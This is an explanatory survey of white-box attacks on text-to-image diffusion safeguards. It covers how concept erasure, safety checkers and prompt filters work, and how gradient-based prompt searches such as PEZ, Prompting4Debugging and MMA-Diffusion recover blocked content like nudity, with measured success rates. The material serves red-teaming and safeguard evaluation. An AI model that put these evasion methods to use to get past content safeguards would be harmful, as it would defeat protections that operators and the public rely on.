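# White-box attacks on text-to-image diffusion models: MMA-Diffusion, Prompting4Debugging and related methods

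## How text-to-image diffusion models work and where their safeguards sit

A text-to-image diffusion model uses neural networks to turn a written prompt into a picture by removing noise, step by step, from a random starting pattern. Developers add safeguards to keep these models from producing certain content, such as sexual images, violence or imitations of a living artist. In a white-box attack, someone who has the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained networks) tries to make the model produce that content anyway. The attacker can use the weights to compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would change the output, and can then search for a successful input systematically instead of guessing.

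In *To Generate or Not?*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) tested a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly released image model, that had been edited with a method called ESD to remove churches. They gave it 50 prompts describing churches, and it still produced a church for 14% of them. They then used gradients to choose three extra tokens (words or pieces of words) to put in front of each prompt, and the figure rose to 60%. The edited model's weights were the same in both tests, so it could still generate churches. For many prompts, the edit had only stopped the ordinary wording from producing one.

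### From prompt to picture

Most of the research concerns Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022. It follows a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Running a diffusion process on every pixel takes a lot of computation, so they first trained a pair of networks called an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a smaller array, the latent, and its decoder turns the latent back into an image. All the noise removal happens in the latent.

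Suppose the prompt is "a church on a hill". A tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the system looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. The text encoder then converts these embeddings into new vectors that reflect context. In Stable Diffusion this encoder is the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The rest of the system receives the prompt only as the text encoder's output vectors.

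Image generation begins with a latent of pure random noise. A noise predictor called the U-Net estimates the noise in the current latent. The sampler subtracts part of that estimate, and the cycle repeats, typically around 50 times. After the last step, the decoder converts the clean latent into a picture in a single pass.

Text enters the noise predictor through its cross-attention layers. In each of these layers, every location in the partly formed image yields a query vector, while every text vector yields a key and a value by way of two weight matrices, W_k and W_v. The match between a query and a key determines how much of that token's value flows into that location:

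Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key vector. This is the step where the word "church" can affect the upper half of the picture and "hill" the lower half. Several safeguards edit only these matrices.

An attacker can intervene at different stages of this process. A hard prompt consists of real vocabulary tokens, so anyone could type it into a text box. A soft prompt replaces the token embeddings with arbitrary vectors that need not correspond to any word, and using one requires control over the software. An attacker can also leave the text unchanged and choose the starting noise.

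### The denoising loss and classifier-free guidance

To train the noise predictor, developers take a captioned image, compress it, mix in a known amount of noise and let the network estimate what they added. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared error, averaged (the E in the formula) over images, captions, noise levels and noise samples:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c, t)‖²

| Symbol | Meaning |
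|---|---|
| x, z | An image, and the latent that the encoder computes from it |
| t | The step in the noise process, from 1 (nearly clean) to T (pure noise) |
| ε | Random noise from a standard Gaussian distribution |
| z_t | The latent z with noise mixed in to the level of step t |
| c | The text condition, meaning the text encoder's output for a prompt |
| θ | The weights of the original, unprotected noise predictor |
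| θ′ | The weights of that network after a safeguard has changed them |
| ε_θ(z_t, c, t) | The network's estimate of the noise in z_t, given the prompt |
| ε_θ(z_t, t) | The same estimate with an empty prompt |

Some papers write θ* for the frozen original model and others for the edited one, so two equivalent formulas can look like opposites.

Training reduces the loss by adjusting the weights θ. The loss also depends on c, which depends on the prompt, so an attacker can keep the weights fixed and search for a prompt that makes the loss small on a picture of a church. Several white-box attacks do this or something close to it.

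At generation time Stable Diffusion does not use ε_θ(z_t, c, t) as it stands. It uses classifier-free guidance, a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, devised to trade variety for fidelity. The network makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

ε̃_θ(z_t, c, t) = ε_θ(z_t, t) + α [ε_θ(z_t, c, t) − ε_θ(z_t, t)]

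The guidance scale α is above 1; at 1, the formula would reduce to the ordinary conditional prediction. (Ho and Salimans write the strength as w, which equals α − 1.) One network can make both conditional and unconditional predictions because training randomly replaces the caption with an empty marker, typically in 10–20% of examples according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026).

If the network's predictions were exact, Bayes' rule would make the difference in square brackets the direction in which the picture becomes more recognisable as an instance of c. A network trained only to remove noise would then contain a classifier as a by-product. Ho and Salimans caution that for real networks the difference is not in general the gradient of any classifier. Still, the difference works well enough in practice that safeguards use it with the sign reversed.

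### Test prompts and image classifiers

To compare safeguards, researchers need prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images and a way to judge thousands of images. Most take their prompts from I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. They searched an online gallery of prompts that real users had written for Stable Diffusion, using 26 phrases that covered seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity). They kept up to 250 prompts for each phrase and had 4,703 left after deleting duplicates. Each prompt comes with the random seed and guidance scale of the original image so that other groups can regenerate it.

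Researchers usually use two classifiers to judge generated images. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, and Q16 detects a wider range of inappropriate content. Schramowski and colleagues counted an image as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it. By that rule, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images 39% of the time on I2P.

Neither Q16 nor NudeNet is very reliable. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that Q16 wrongly flags roughly 9% of harmless pictures. Their strongest safeguard reduced the share of flagged images to the same figure, so the true share of inappropriate images may be close to zero. NudeNet counts also vary a good deal between studies. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports 796 images with exposed body parts when Stable Diffusion 1.4 runs through the I2P prompts. *Circumventing Concept Erasure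 Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) reports 382 for the same model and prompts. The studies most likely used different body-part labels or confidence thresholds, so raw counts from different papers are not comparable.

For harmless objects, the generated images are usually checked with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The objects come from Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes that includes churches, French horns and parachutes. Whichever method is used to check the images, the attack success rate should be read alongside the no-attack rate. The first is the share of test prompts that produce the prohibited content under attack, and the second is the share that produce it without an attack. In the church experiment, the attack success rate was 60% and the no-attack rate was 14%.

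### Safeguards around the model

Some safeguards leave the trained networks as they are and add checks or corrections around them. The earliest of these is the prompt filter, which rejects a request before generation starts, either by looking for forbidden words or by passing the prompt to another model. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, list recent examples such as GuardT2I, which uses a language model to detect adversarial prompts. Word lists alone catch little. Schramowski and colleagues found that only 1.5% of the I2P prompts count as toxic by an automatic toxicity score, although a large share of the prompts lead to inappropriate pictures.

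Guidance safeguards act later, during the denoising steps. The simplest is the negative prompt. The user or operator writes down what should not appear, the text encoder turns this into a condition c_S, and ε_θ(z_t, c_S, t) takes the place of the empty-prompt prediction in the guidance formula, so that each step moves away from the unwanted content. Schramowski and colleagues' own method, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), keeps the empty-prompt prediction and subtracts a separate safety term γ:

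ε̄_θ = ε_θ(z_t, t) + α [ε_θ(z_t, c, t) − ε_θ(z_t, t) − γ]

γ = μ [ε_θ(z_t, c_S, t) − ε_θ(z_t, t)]

The factor μ has a separate value for each element of the latent. It is zero wherever the prompt does not seem to steer towards the unwanted concept, so a harmless prompt, such as one for a picture of a French horn, should produce a nearly unchanged image. A warm-up period can delay the correction until the rough composition exists, and a momentum term strengthens the correction where its direction stays the same across steps. On I2P, the rate of inappropriate images fell from 39% to 29% with the weakest of four settings and to 9% with the strongest. A negative prompt reduced it to 18%.

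SLD works only because the model can represent what it is supposed to avoid. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore advise against removing all such material from the training data. The unwanted concept remains in the weights, and the safeguard is a few lines of arithmetic at each denoising step.

The last check, Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker, runs after the decoder. It was released without documentation, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, used the public code to work out how it worked. CLIP's image encoder converts the finished picture into a vector. The checker then computes the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors align) between this vector and 17 fixed vectors, each the CLIP encoding of a phrase for a sensitive concept. If any similarity exceeds the threshold for its concept, the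 user gets a black image. Three more vectors represent especially sensitive concepts, and a picture close to any of them lowers all 17 thresholds. The code contained only the vectors, not the phrases.

Anyone who runs the software can delete a prompt filter, a guidance term or a safety checker. Gandikota and colleagues cite a tutorial advertised as a way to remove the checker in five seconds. Users of a hosted service can't do this because the operator runs the code, so they must find an input that gets past the check. Attacks on these components are therefore most useful for testing hosted systems, or for showing developers how much a filter would stop.

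### Safeguards in the weights

A safeguard that changes the weights themselves cannot be switched off by deleting code. The most thorough way to build one is to filter the training data and retrain the model. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained this way, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Using NudeNet, Gandikota and colleagues counted 417 images with exposed body parts on I2P, against 796 for version 1.4. Either the filter had missed a good deal, or the model had pieced the content together from what remained. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because version 2.0 has a different text encoder, and nobody had filtered that encoder's training data.

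Concept erasure is the cheap alternative: take a finished model and edit it so that it no longer generates a chosen object, style or kind of content. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in the same paper, is the method that later attacks test most often. It starts from a desired probability distribution over images:

P_θ′(x) ∝ P_θ(x) / P_θ(c | x)^η

Images that the original model would associate strongly with the concept c become less likely, and the exponent η sets how much less. Bayes' rule replaces P_θ(c | x) with a ratio of P_θ(x | c) to P_θ(x), and taking the gradient of the logarithm turns the division into a subtraction. Since a noise prediction is, up to a scale factor, the gradient of a log probability, the result is a training target for the noise predictor:

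ε_θ′(z_t, c, t) ← ε_θ(z_t, t) − η [ε_θ(z_t, c, t) − ε_θ(z_t, t)]

This is the guidance formula with the direction of guidance reversed. With η = 1, the target is as far from the empty-prompt prediction as the original model's prediction for "church" is, but on the opposite side. Training minimises the squared distance between the two sides of the arrow, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives this loss in full. Training needs no images, because at each step the edited model generates a partly denoised latent from the concept's name. A frozen copy of the original model then makes its two predictions for that latent, which are combined to form the target.

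ESD comes in two variants. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so it mainly affects prompts that name the concept, and Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for artists' styles. ESD-u changes the other layers of the U-Net and suits content that can appear even when the prompt doesn't name it. With ESD-u, the NudeNet count on I2P dropped from 796 to 134. ResNet-50 recognised a French horn in 99.6% of the images the original model generated for that class, and in 0.4% after erasure. Average accuracy on the classes that were meant to be preserved also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Raising η strengthens the erasure but does more damage to other concepts.

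Gandikota and colleagues found churches harder to erase. They still measured 54.2% after erasure, down from 73.8%, and noticed that the edit tended to remove crosses and leave the building. Zhang and colleagues, in the experiment described at the start, found 14% on prompts written by a language model. Pham and colleagues, who trained their own ESD models with the published scripts, found 0.8%. All three groups used Stable Diffusion 1.4. The no-attack rate evidently depends on the prompts and on details of the training run, so an attack result for "ESD" applies to the particular copy that was tested.

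Other erasure methods change how the model connects words to images. *Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) takes a few example images of the concept, records how strongly each image location attends to the concept's tokens, and fine-tunes the U-Net to push the sum of the squared attention values towards zero. For some concepts this takes about 35 steps and 30 seconds. According to the same paper, deleting the word from the vocabulary would not be enough, because a new embedding can be learned that brings the concept back, and the deletion would also harm prompts that share a token with the deleted word. Ablating Concepts, by Nupur Kumari and colleagues, redirects the concept to a broader, related concept. In Kim and Qi's general formulation, the edited model's prediction for "church" should match the original model's prediction for an anchor such as "building".

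Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training at all. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, treat the change as a least-squares problem for the cross-attention matrices W_k and W_v. Let E be the set of concepts to edit, P the set to preserve, c_i and c_j their text encodings, and W_old the existing matrix. The new matrix W minimises

Σ_E ‖W c_i − v_i‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

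where v_i is the old matrix's output for a replacement concept, for example "art" in place of an artist's name. The minimum has an exact formula:

W = (Σ_E v_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ) (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

Computing it takes less than a minute, and Gandikota and colleagues removed up to 100 artists' styles at once before image quality declined.

Gandikota and colleagues presented ESD as a permanent removal that "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". The formulas give some reason to doubt this. ESD sets a target for the encoding of the concept's name, and UCE sets one for each encoding on its two lists. Neither method sets a target for any other vector that might reach the noise predictor, so the effect on those vectors depends on how far the edit generalises. Researchers have used white-box attacks to test whether some of them still produce an image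 of a church.

These methods date from 2023 but are still used as baselines. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), for example, compares against ESD, Ablating Concepts and UCE. They do not always work on newer image models. Stable Diffusion 3 uses flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity instead of noise, and *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) reports that the original ESD procedure is incompatible with it. ESD's loss can be adapted, and one baseline in *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) applies a version of it to velocities instead of noise predictions. UCE is easier to transfer because, as *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes, it applies to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. A result on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is therefore evidence about a family of methods, and only indirect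 evidence about current products.

### Levels of access

Attacks differ in how much of the system the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker can read the weights and compute gradients through the whole model. Pham and colleagues assume that the attacker has the erased model's weights and components, knows the erasure method, can find example images of the concept and has a fair amount of computing power. They also assume that the attacker may not change the weights. Changing them would make the task trivial, because fine-tuning an erased model on enough pictures of churches would teach it to generate churches again.

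An attacker may instead have access to only one component of a closed service. For example, the service might use the same CLIP text encoder that anyone can download, so the attacker can compute gradients through the encoder but not the rest of the system. A public model or component that stands in for a closed one is called a surrogate. The attack works only if it transfers, meaning that an input found on the surrogate also succeeds on the target. With black-box access, the attacker cannot compute gradients through the target and can only send prompts and inspect the resulting images.

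Researchers disagree about how much the strongest assumption, white-box access, matters. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2023) calls it the main weakness of Prompting4Debugging, an attack that searches for prompts using the protected model's own noise predictor. *Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents the attack as a tool for developers to debug their models before deployment. Requiring white-box access matters little for that purpose, since developers have the weights of their own models. It matters more for outsiders attacking a closed service, who would need a surrogate model or a search through prompts and outputs.

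## How gradients are used to search for words

Gradients only describe the effect of very small changes, but a prompt changes by whole tokens. "Church" can be replaced with "chapel", but no token lies a hundredth of the way from one to the other. Trying every combination is also infeasible. CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, so the three tokens that Zhang and colleagues put in front of their church prompts allow more than 100 trillion combinations.

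Attackers have three ways around this. They can optimise the vectors directly without requiring them to match real tokens, optimise them while repeatedly rounding to the nearest real tokens, or use the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, which they then test. All three come from research on language models, much of it unrelated to attacks.

The differences are easier to see with a toy vocabulary of four tokens, each with an embedding of two numbers: A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (0, 1) and D = (1, 1). The prompt is one token long, and the loss is the squared distance from a target at (0.9, 0.8), which stands in for the quantity a real attack tries to reduce. D has the lowest loss (0.05), followed by B (0.65), C (0.85) and A (1.45). At any point e, the gradient of the loss is 2(e − target).

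### Soft prompts

Ordinary gradient descent starts at (0.2, 0.1) and, with a step size of 0.1, covers a fifth of the remaining distance to (0.9, 0.8) at every step. It soon gets very close to that point, where the loss is zero. The resulting soft prompt has a lower loss than any token, but it can't be typed because it doesn't correspond to a token.

Rounding the finished vector to its nearest token would give D, the right answer, but only because the toy loss is so regular. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) note in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, citing earlier work, that rounding a well-trained soft prompt in a real model damages it badly. When they used the language model GPT-2 Large to classify film reviews, a soft prompt reached 93% accuracy and their best hard prompts about 88%. But the hard prompts also worked on other models, where the soft prompt was useless because each model has its own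 embedding space.

More surprisingly, hard prompts worked better than soft ones in their image experiment. They optimised prompts to match a picture according to CLIP, then gave them to a version of Stable Diffusion 2 with the same text encoder. Across four image collections, the pictures from hard prompts scored between 0.60 and 0.71 for similarity to the original, while those from soft prompts of the same length scored between 0.41 and 0.55. Apparently, a vector that doesn't have to correspond to a real token can match the picture well according to CLIP without giving the noise predictor much useful information.

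Chin and colleagues saw something similar when they attacked copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which ESD had erased an object. They tested only prompts that no longer produced the object. A soft prompt built from scratch brought French horns back for 25% of these prompts, while a hard prompt of the same length did so for 63%. For cars, the rates were 34% and 40%. When the attack instead kept the original wording and only inserted extra vectors between the words, the soft version did better on cars, recovering them for 42% of prompts compared with 35% for the hard version. Restricting the search to real tokens therefore doesn't always weaken the attack.

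### Rounding to the nearest token

The method that Wen and colleagues introduced, PEZ, keeps a soft vector throughout the search but never computes the loss there. At each step it finds the real token nearest to the vector, computes the gradient at that token, and applies this gradient to the soft vector:

p′ = Proj(p)

p ← p − s ∇L(p′)

Here p is the soft vector, Proj replaces it with the nearest token embedding, and s is the step size. The toy search runs as follows.

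| Step | Soft vector | Nearest token | Loss at the token | Gradient at the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.20, 0.10) | A | 1.45 | (−1.8, −1.6) |
| 2 | (0.38, 0.26) | A | 1.45 | (−1.8, −1.6) |
| 3 | (0.56, 0.42) | B | 0.65 | (0.2, −1.6) |
| 4 | (0.54, 0.58) | D | 0.05 | (0.2, 0.4) |
| 5 | (0.52, 0.54) | D | 0.05 | (0.2, 0.4) |
| 6 | (0.50, 0.50) | tie | – | – |

The first update moves the soft vector but does not change the token. The second update adds to that movement and carries the vector across the boundary to B. Some earlier methods replaced the vector with its rounded value after every step. In the toy example, such a search would never leave A, because a single step leads to (0.18, 0.16), which rounds back to (0, 0), and the next step starts from the same place. Wen and colleagues borrowed their solution from research on neural networks with binary weights, where training keeps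 a continuous copy of each weight and uses the rounded values only for the computation.

The last rows of the table show a weakness in the search. D is the best token available, but the target lies slightly to one side of it, so the gradient at D is not zero and the vector keeps moving. At (0.5, 0.5), all four tokens are equally near, and an unlucky tie-break would send the search back to A, where the loss is 1.45.

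The usual remedy is to save the best prompt seen so far rather than the last one. In Prompting4Debugging, Chin and colleagues generate an image from the current prompt at regular intervals and keep the prompt whose image most resembles the target image. The drift also occurs outside the toy example. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) reports that PEZ "oscillates wildly around high quality prompts". Its best prompts were about as good as those of competing methods, but its average prompt was much worse.

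Prompting4Debugging uses the PEZ update with a loss that compares the protected model's noise predictions with those of an unprotected model. UnlearnDiffAtk, by Zhang and colleagues, also maps optimised embeddings back to tokens, but it computes its loss using only the erased model.

### Ranking token swaps

A search can also stay on real tokens the whole time and use the gradient to guess which swap would help. If token w replaces token v, the embedding jumps from e_v to e_w. With g as the gradient at the current token, the estimated change in the loss is

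L(w) − L(v) ≈ g · (e_w − e_v)

To get this estimate for the whole vocabulary at once, the program writes each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at that token's place and 0 everywhere else. As *ADAPT* (2026) explains, multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the same result as looking the token up, but unlike a lookup, the multiplication has a gradient. One backward pass through the model then scores every token at every position. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that exact scores would require a separate forward pass for each possible swap. For three tokens from CLIP's vocabulary, that would be nearly 150,000 passes at every step.

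In the toy example the search stands at A, where the gradient is (−1.8, −1.6).

| Swap A for | Predicted change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| B | −1.8 | −0.80 |
| C | −1.6 | −0.60 |
| D | −3.4 | −1.40 |

The estimates rank the tokens correctly but get the sizes of the changes wrong. The prediction for D is impossible, since the loss at A is only 1.45 and cannot fall below zero. The estimate assumes the loss changes linearly, and for this loss the error equals the squared length of the jump, so distant tokens look better than they are. With a fifth token at (2, 2), the ranking would also be wrong. The predicted change for that token is −6.8, the best of all, but choosing it would raise the loss by 1.20. The better search methods therefore use the ranking to choose a shortlist and compute the true loss for the candidates on it.

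The idea goes back to *HotFlip* (2017), which used one-hot gradients to find single-character changes that fool a text classifier. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) applied it to prompts to measure what language models know. It shortlists the tokens with the best estimates for one position, runs the model once for each candidate and keeps the best one. When the search ends, it returns the best prompt from the whole run.

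In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used a similar procedure, greedy coordinate gradient, to attack the safety training of chat models. It shortlists replacement tokens for every position, draws a random batch of single-token swaps from these lists, computes the true loss of each and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. *MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of greedy search to image models. It starts from random tokens and looks for a prompt whose text encoding matches that of a prompt the filter would reject.

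Greedy search needs hundreds of loss evaluations per step, so each one has to take little compute. Williams and colleagues calculate that, with the batch size Zou and colleagues recommend, judging candidates by finished pictures would require generating at least 512 images at every step. The attacks on image models therefore compute the loss from the text encoder's output or from noise predictions at individual denoising steps.

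### How much the gradient helps

Williams and colleagues compared these methods most directly on a harmless task. They took 100 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, generated pictures with version 2.1, and used each method to search for a prompt that matched a given picture according to CLIP. Greedy search did about as well as random search, which swaps tokens at random and keeps any change that lowers the loss. Both came close to their best results within about 25 steps. PEZ improved more slowly, but its final prompts produced images closer to the originals, and it needed less computing time.

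Zou and colleagues had found the reverse on language models, where greedy search broke the safety training and PEZ did not. Williams and colleagues have no explanation for the difference, and no method seems best in general.

They also found that a prompt with a low loss does not necessarily reproduce the image well. The optimised prompts matched the pictures better than the original prompts did, as measured by CLIP. But ordinary captions from an image-captioning model produced images about as close to the originals as PEZ's prompts did, and closer than the prompts from greedy search did.

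Trying random tokens is a useful control for attacks on erased models. Zhang and colleagues did this with a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which ESD had removed nudity. Without an attack, the success rate was 20%. Random text raised it to 58% with a budget of 40 tries, matching the 40 optimisation steps of UnlearnDiffAtk, which raised it to 76%. About two-thirds of UnlearnDiffAtk's gain therefore required no gradient.

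Chin and colleagues' French horn tests had very different results. Prompts made entirely of random tokens brought the horn back in 0.5% of cases, against 63% for optimised ones. The two groups' results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues kept the original prompt, which already described the content, so any disturbance might be enough to get around the edit. Chin and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. When they inserted random tokens into the original horn prompts, the rate was 19%. Optimising the inserted tokens raised it only to 30%, so gradients matter most when the search has to build the description from nothing.

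### Why the prompts read as gibberish

Optimised prompts typically mix recognisable words with fragments, stray punctuation and pieces of other languages. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, trace this to the objective. To make a language model give an answer a, the search looks for a prompt q that minimises

−log P(a | q)

and nothing in this expression rewards q for being a sentence. Strings that are not sentences vastly outnumber those that are, so the lowest loss will usually belong to a jumble. By Bayes' rule, the most probable prompt for a given answer minimises −log P(a | q) − log P(q), and the second term penalises unnatural text. On 371 trivia questions with a small Llama model, greedy search without this term found prompts that made the model more confident of the answer than the human-written question did, but the prompts were far less fluent.

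Grammar takes up tokens that could carry content, in prompts for images as well as text. For a picture of a friendly goblin, greedy search in Williams and colleagues' study selected the name of *Critical Role*, a web series about the game Dungeons & Dragons, which evokes many fantasy creatures. In Shin and colleagues' test on film reviews, the best prompt for the language model RoBERTa added the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review. With this prompt, RoBERTa classified 91% of reviews correctly, compared with 85% for the hand-written "this movie was".

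Optimised prompts look jumbled but have some structure. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) measured how predictable each token is from the one before it, and found optimised prompts more orderly than random strings but less so than natural text. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) examined six language models in *Evil twins are not that evil* and found that the last token is often intelligible and strongly affects the output. Human experts could also reliably identify the most influential tokens after the fact. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) report in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* that these tokens are mostly nouns and punctuation, and that the prompts as a whole favour tokens that are rare in the training data. They suggest that the model has learned rare tokens less thoroughly, which may give these tokens a stronger signal during the search.

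The evidence conflicts on whether the rest is filler. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched for unreadable prompts that make a language model behave as it does on a given natural prompt. Replacing single tokens with an "unknown" marker generally degraded the optimised prompts more than the natural ones. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) acknowledges that it does not explain why ill-formed prompts can outperform human ones. All these studies concern language models, and CLIP's text encoder, which learned from image captions, may behave differently.

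### What limits on length and wording cost

An attacker may want a short or readable prompt, for instance because a filter could flag gibberish. Limiting the length reduces success only slightly. Wen and colleagues found that extra tokens always lowered the CLIP loss, but that Stable Diffusion's images matched the target images best at about 16 tokens, because longer prompts overfitted to CLIP. In Zhang and colleagues' nudity test, success stayed between 71% and 76% with three to nine added tokens, with no clear trend. Chin and colleagues tried 8, 16 and 32 tokens against the same kind of erased model and succeeded on 55%, 51% and 59% of prompts. At least one of the three lengths worked for 78% of prompts, so testing a single length underestimates how many are vulnerable.

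Banning words does little to hinder these searches. Melamed and colleagues (2023) removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in their model's vocabulary, and the results did not change significantly. Wen and colleagues showed that PEZ could reproduce a picture without using a word that an image service had banned, and that it could work around further bans.

Keeping the user's original words more than halved the success rate of Prompting4Debugging's hard prompts on French horns but made little difference for nudity (51% against 47%).

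How much a fluency requirement reduces a prompt's effectiveness depends on how strict the requirement is. When Wen and colleagues gave a fluency term a very small weight, accuracy on GPT-2 Large stayed at about 88%. On a larger model to which they transferred the prompts, it went from 71.7% to 72.4%, a change well within the margin of error. The prompts were still not coherent English. In Melamed and colleagues' 2023 experiments, a fluency penalty made the prompts less strange, but the version without the penalty matched the original behaviour better on 70 of 100 prompts.

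Even with the fluency term, greedy search produced gibberish when Nando Tezoh and colleagues started it from random tokens. This may be because swapping in one natural word helps little when its neighbours are nonsense. The results were much more natural when the search started from a question written by a second model, which they had trained to generate questions from answers. However, the target model's confidence in the answer was then lower than with the human-written question. Their own method replaces greedy search with random sampling that favours prompts that are both fluent and effective. It produced readable questions with a small loss of confidence.

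Unlike a language model, CLIP does not assign probabilities to sentences, so Williams and colleagues had to connect it to GPT-2 to test AutoDAN, which builds a prompt one token at a time and favours likely continuations. AutoDAN was the only optimiser in their comparison to produce readable prompts. Adding GPT-2 also raised its prompts' CLIP similarity scores and brought the resulting images closer to the originals. The preference for natural text may have kept the search away from strings that exploit quirks of CLIP but have little effect on the image model.

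## MMA-Diffusion: attacking the text encoder and the image checker

MMA-Diffusion (Yang et al., CVPR 2024) targets the checks around a model. It combines a text attack and an image attack, which can also be used separately. The text attack rewrites a prompt so that it passes a word filter. The image attack alters a picture uploaded for editing so that the edited result passes the safety checker.

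For the text half of the attack, the attacker computes gradients only through the text encoder, while the image half requires gradients through both the image model and the safety checker. This difference largely explains why the rewritten prompts often work on systems the attacker has never examined, while the altered pictures mostly fail against unfamiliar checkers.

### Matching the encoding of a blocked prompt

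Suppose a filter rejects every prompt that contains the word "church", and an attacker wants a picture of "a church on a hill". The attacker runs this target prompt through the text encoder and keeps the result. A search then looks for another string of tokens, none of them on the blocked list, whose encoding points in nearly the same direction:

maximise cos(τ(p_target), τ(p_adv)), where cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

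Here τ is the text encoder, p_target is the blocked prompt and p_adv is its replacement. If encodings had only two numbers and the target's were (3, 4), a candidate at (2, 3) would score 0.998 and one at (4, 1) would score 0.78. A candidate at (6, 8) is twice as long as the target but would score the maximum of 1, because cosine similarity ignores length.

MMA-Diffusion uses the greedy search described in the previous section, but first gives every token on the blocked list the worst possible score, before shortlisting replacements, so the search never picks one. An attacker who finds that a service rejects another word can add it to the list and rerun the search. Each prompt took Yang and colleagues about six minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

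This objective doesn't involve the noise predictor, which receives the prompt only as the encoder's output, so two prompts with identical encodings have the same effect on it. A service that uses a public text encoder can therefore be exposed even if its operator keeps the noise predictor secret. Papers usually class MMA-Diffusion as a white-box attack, but for the text part of the attack, the attacker needs only the encoder's weights.

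In practice the match is looser than this argument suggests. Yang and colleagues write the encoding as a single vector, but the cross-attention layers receive one vector per token, so two prompts can score well on the formula and still give those layers somewhat different inputs.

For the same reason, the attack is limited against an erased model. If ESD has removed churches, a string that encodes exactly like "a church on a hill" will produce the same picture as that sentence, with no church in it. The search finds new wording for a request that a filter would block. It doesn't use the erased noise predictor, so it doesn't look for inputs that the erasure failed to cover.

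Later measurements fit this. *Universally Unfiltered and Unseen* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a rival attack, U3-Attack, and tested MMA-Diffusion alongside it on 280 prompts for adult content. Yan and colleagues counted a success when at least one of two images contained such content, and averaged the results of three classifiers. MMA-Diffusion succeeded on 92% of prompts with unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.5, on 40% with the strongest setting of the guidance safeguard SLD, and on 30% with an ESD model. Part of the 30% may be content that the erasure never suppressed. The paper gives no success rate for the original prompts on the ESD model, so the attack's contribution is unknown.

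### Results on open models

Yang and colleagues took 1,000 captions rated almost certainly unsafe for adult content from LAION-COCO, a large public collection of image captions. They kept a caption only if Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker blocked the image generated from the original but accepted the image generated from the caption without the listed words. Without an attack, therefore, none of the censored captions produced an image that the checker blocked. This selection favours the attack, since it keeps only content that Stable Diffusion readily generates from the original caption.

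Three automatic detectors scored the images: Q16, the built-in safety checker, and MHSC, a classifier that Yiting Qu and colleagues developed to detect several kinds of unsafe image. Yang and colleagues ran the search for Stable Diffusion 1.5, then reused the resulting prompts on SDXL, a larger successor, and on SLD at its medium setting. The rates below are averages over the three detectors.

| Model | At least one of four images | A single image |
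|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 83.37% | 67.54% |
| SDXL | 73.70% | 44.84% |
| SLD (medium) | 76.73% | 53.37% |

The number of images generated per prompt strongly affects the attack's success rate. With four images, SDXL looks almost as vulnerable as the older model, but with one image the gap is 23 percentage points. The effect was larger on an open reimplementation of OpenAI's DALL·E 2, where the attack succeeded for about 5% of prompts with one image and about 60% with 25.

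These rates measure how well the new prompts recover the blocked content. They don't test the prompt filter, because although a prompt had to pass a filter to count as a success, that filter used the same word list that the search had avoided.

Yang and colleagues argue that the attack transfers to SDXL because encoders trained on similar data represent text in similar ways. A simpler reason to expect some transfer is also that one of SDXL's two text encoders is the CLIP encoder that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses.

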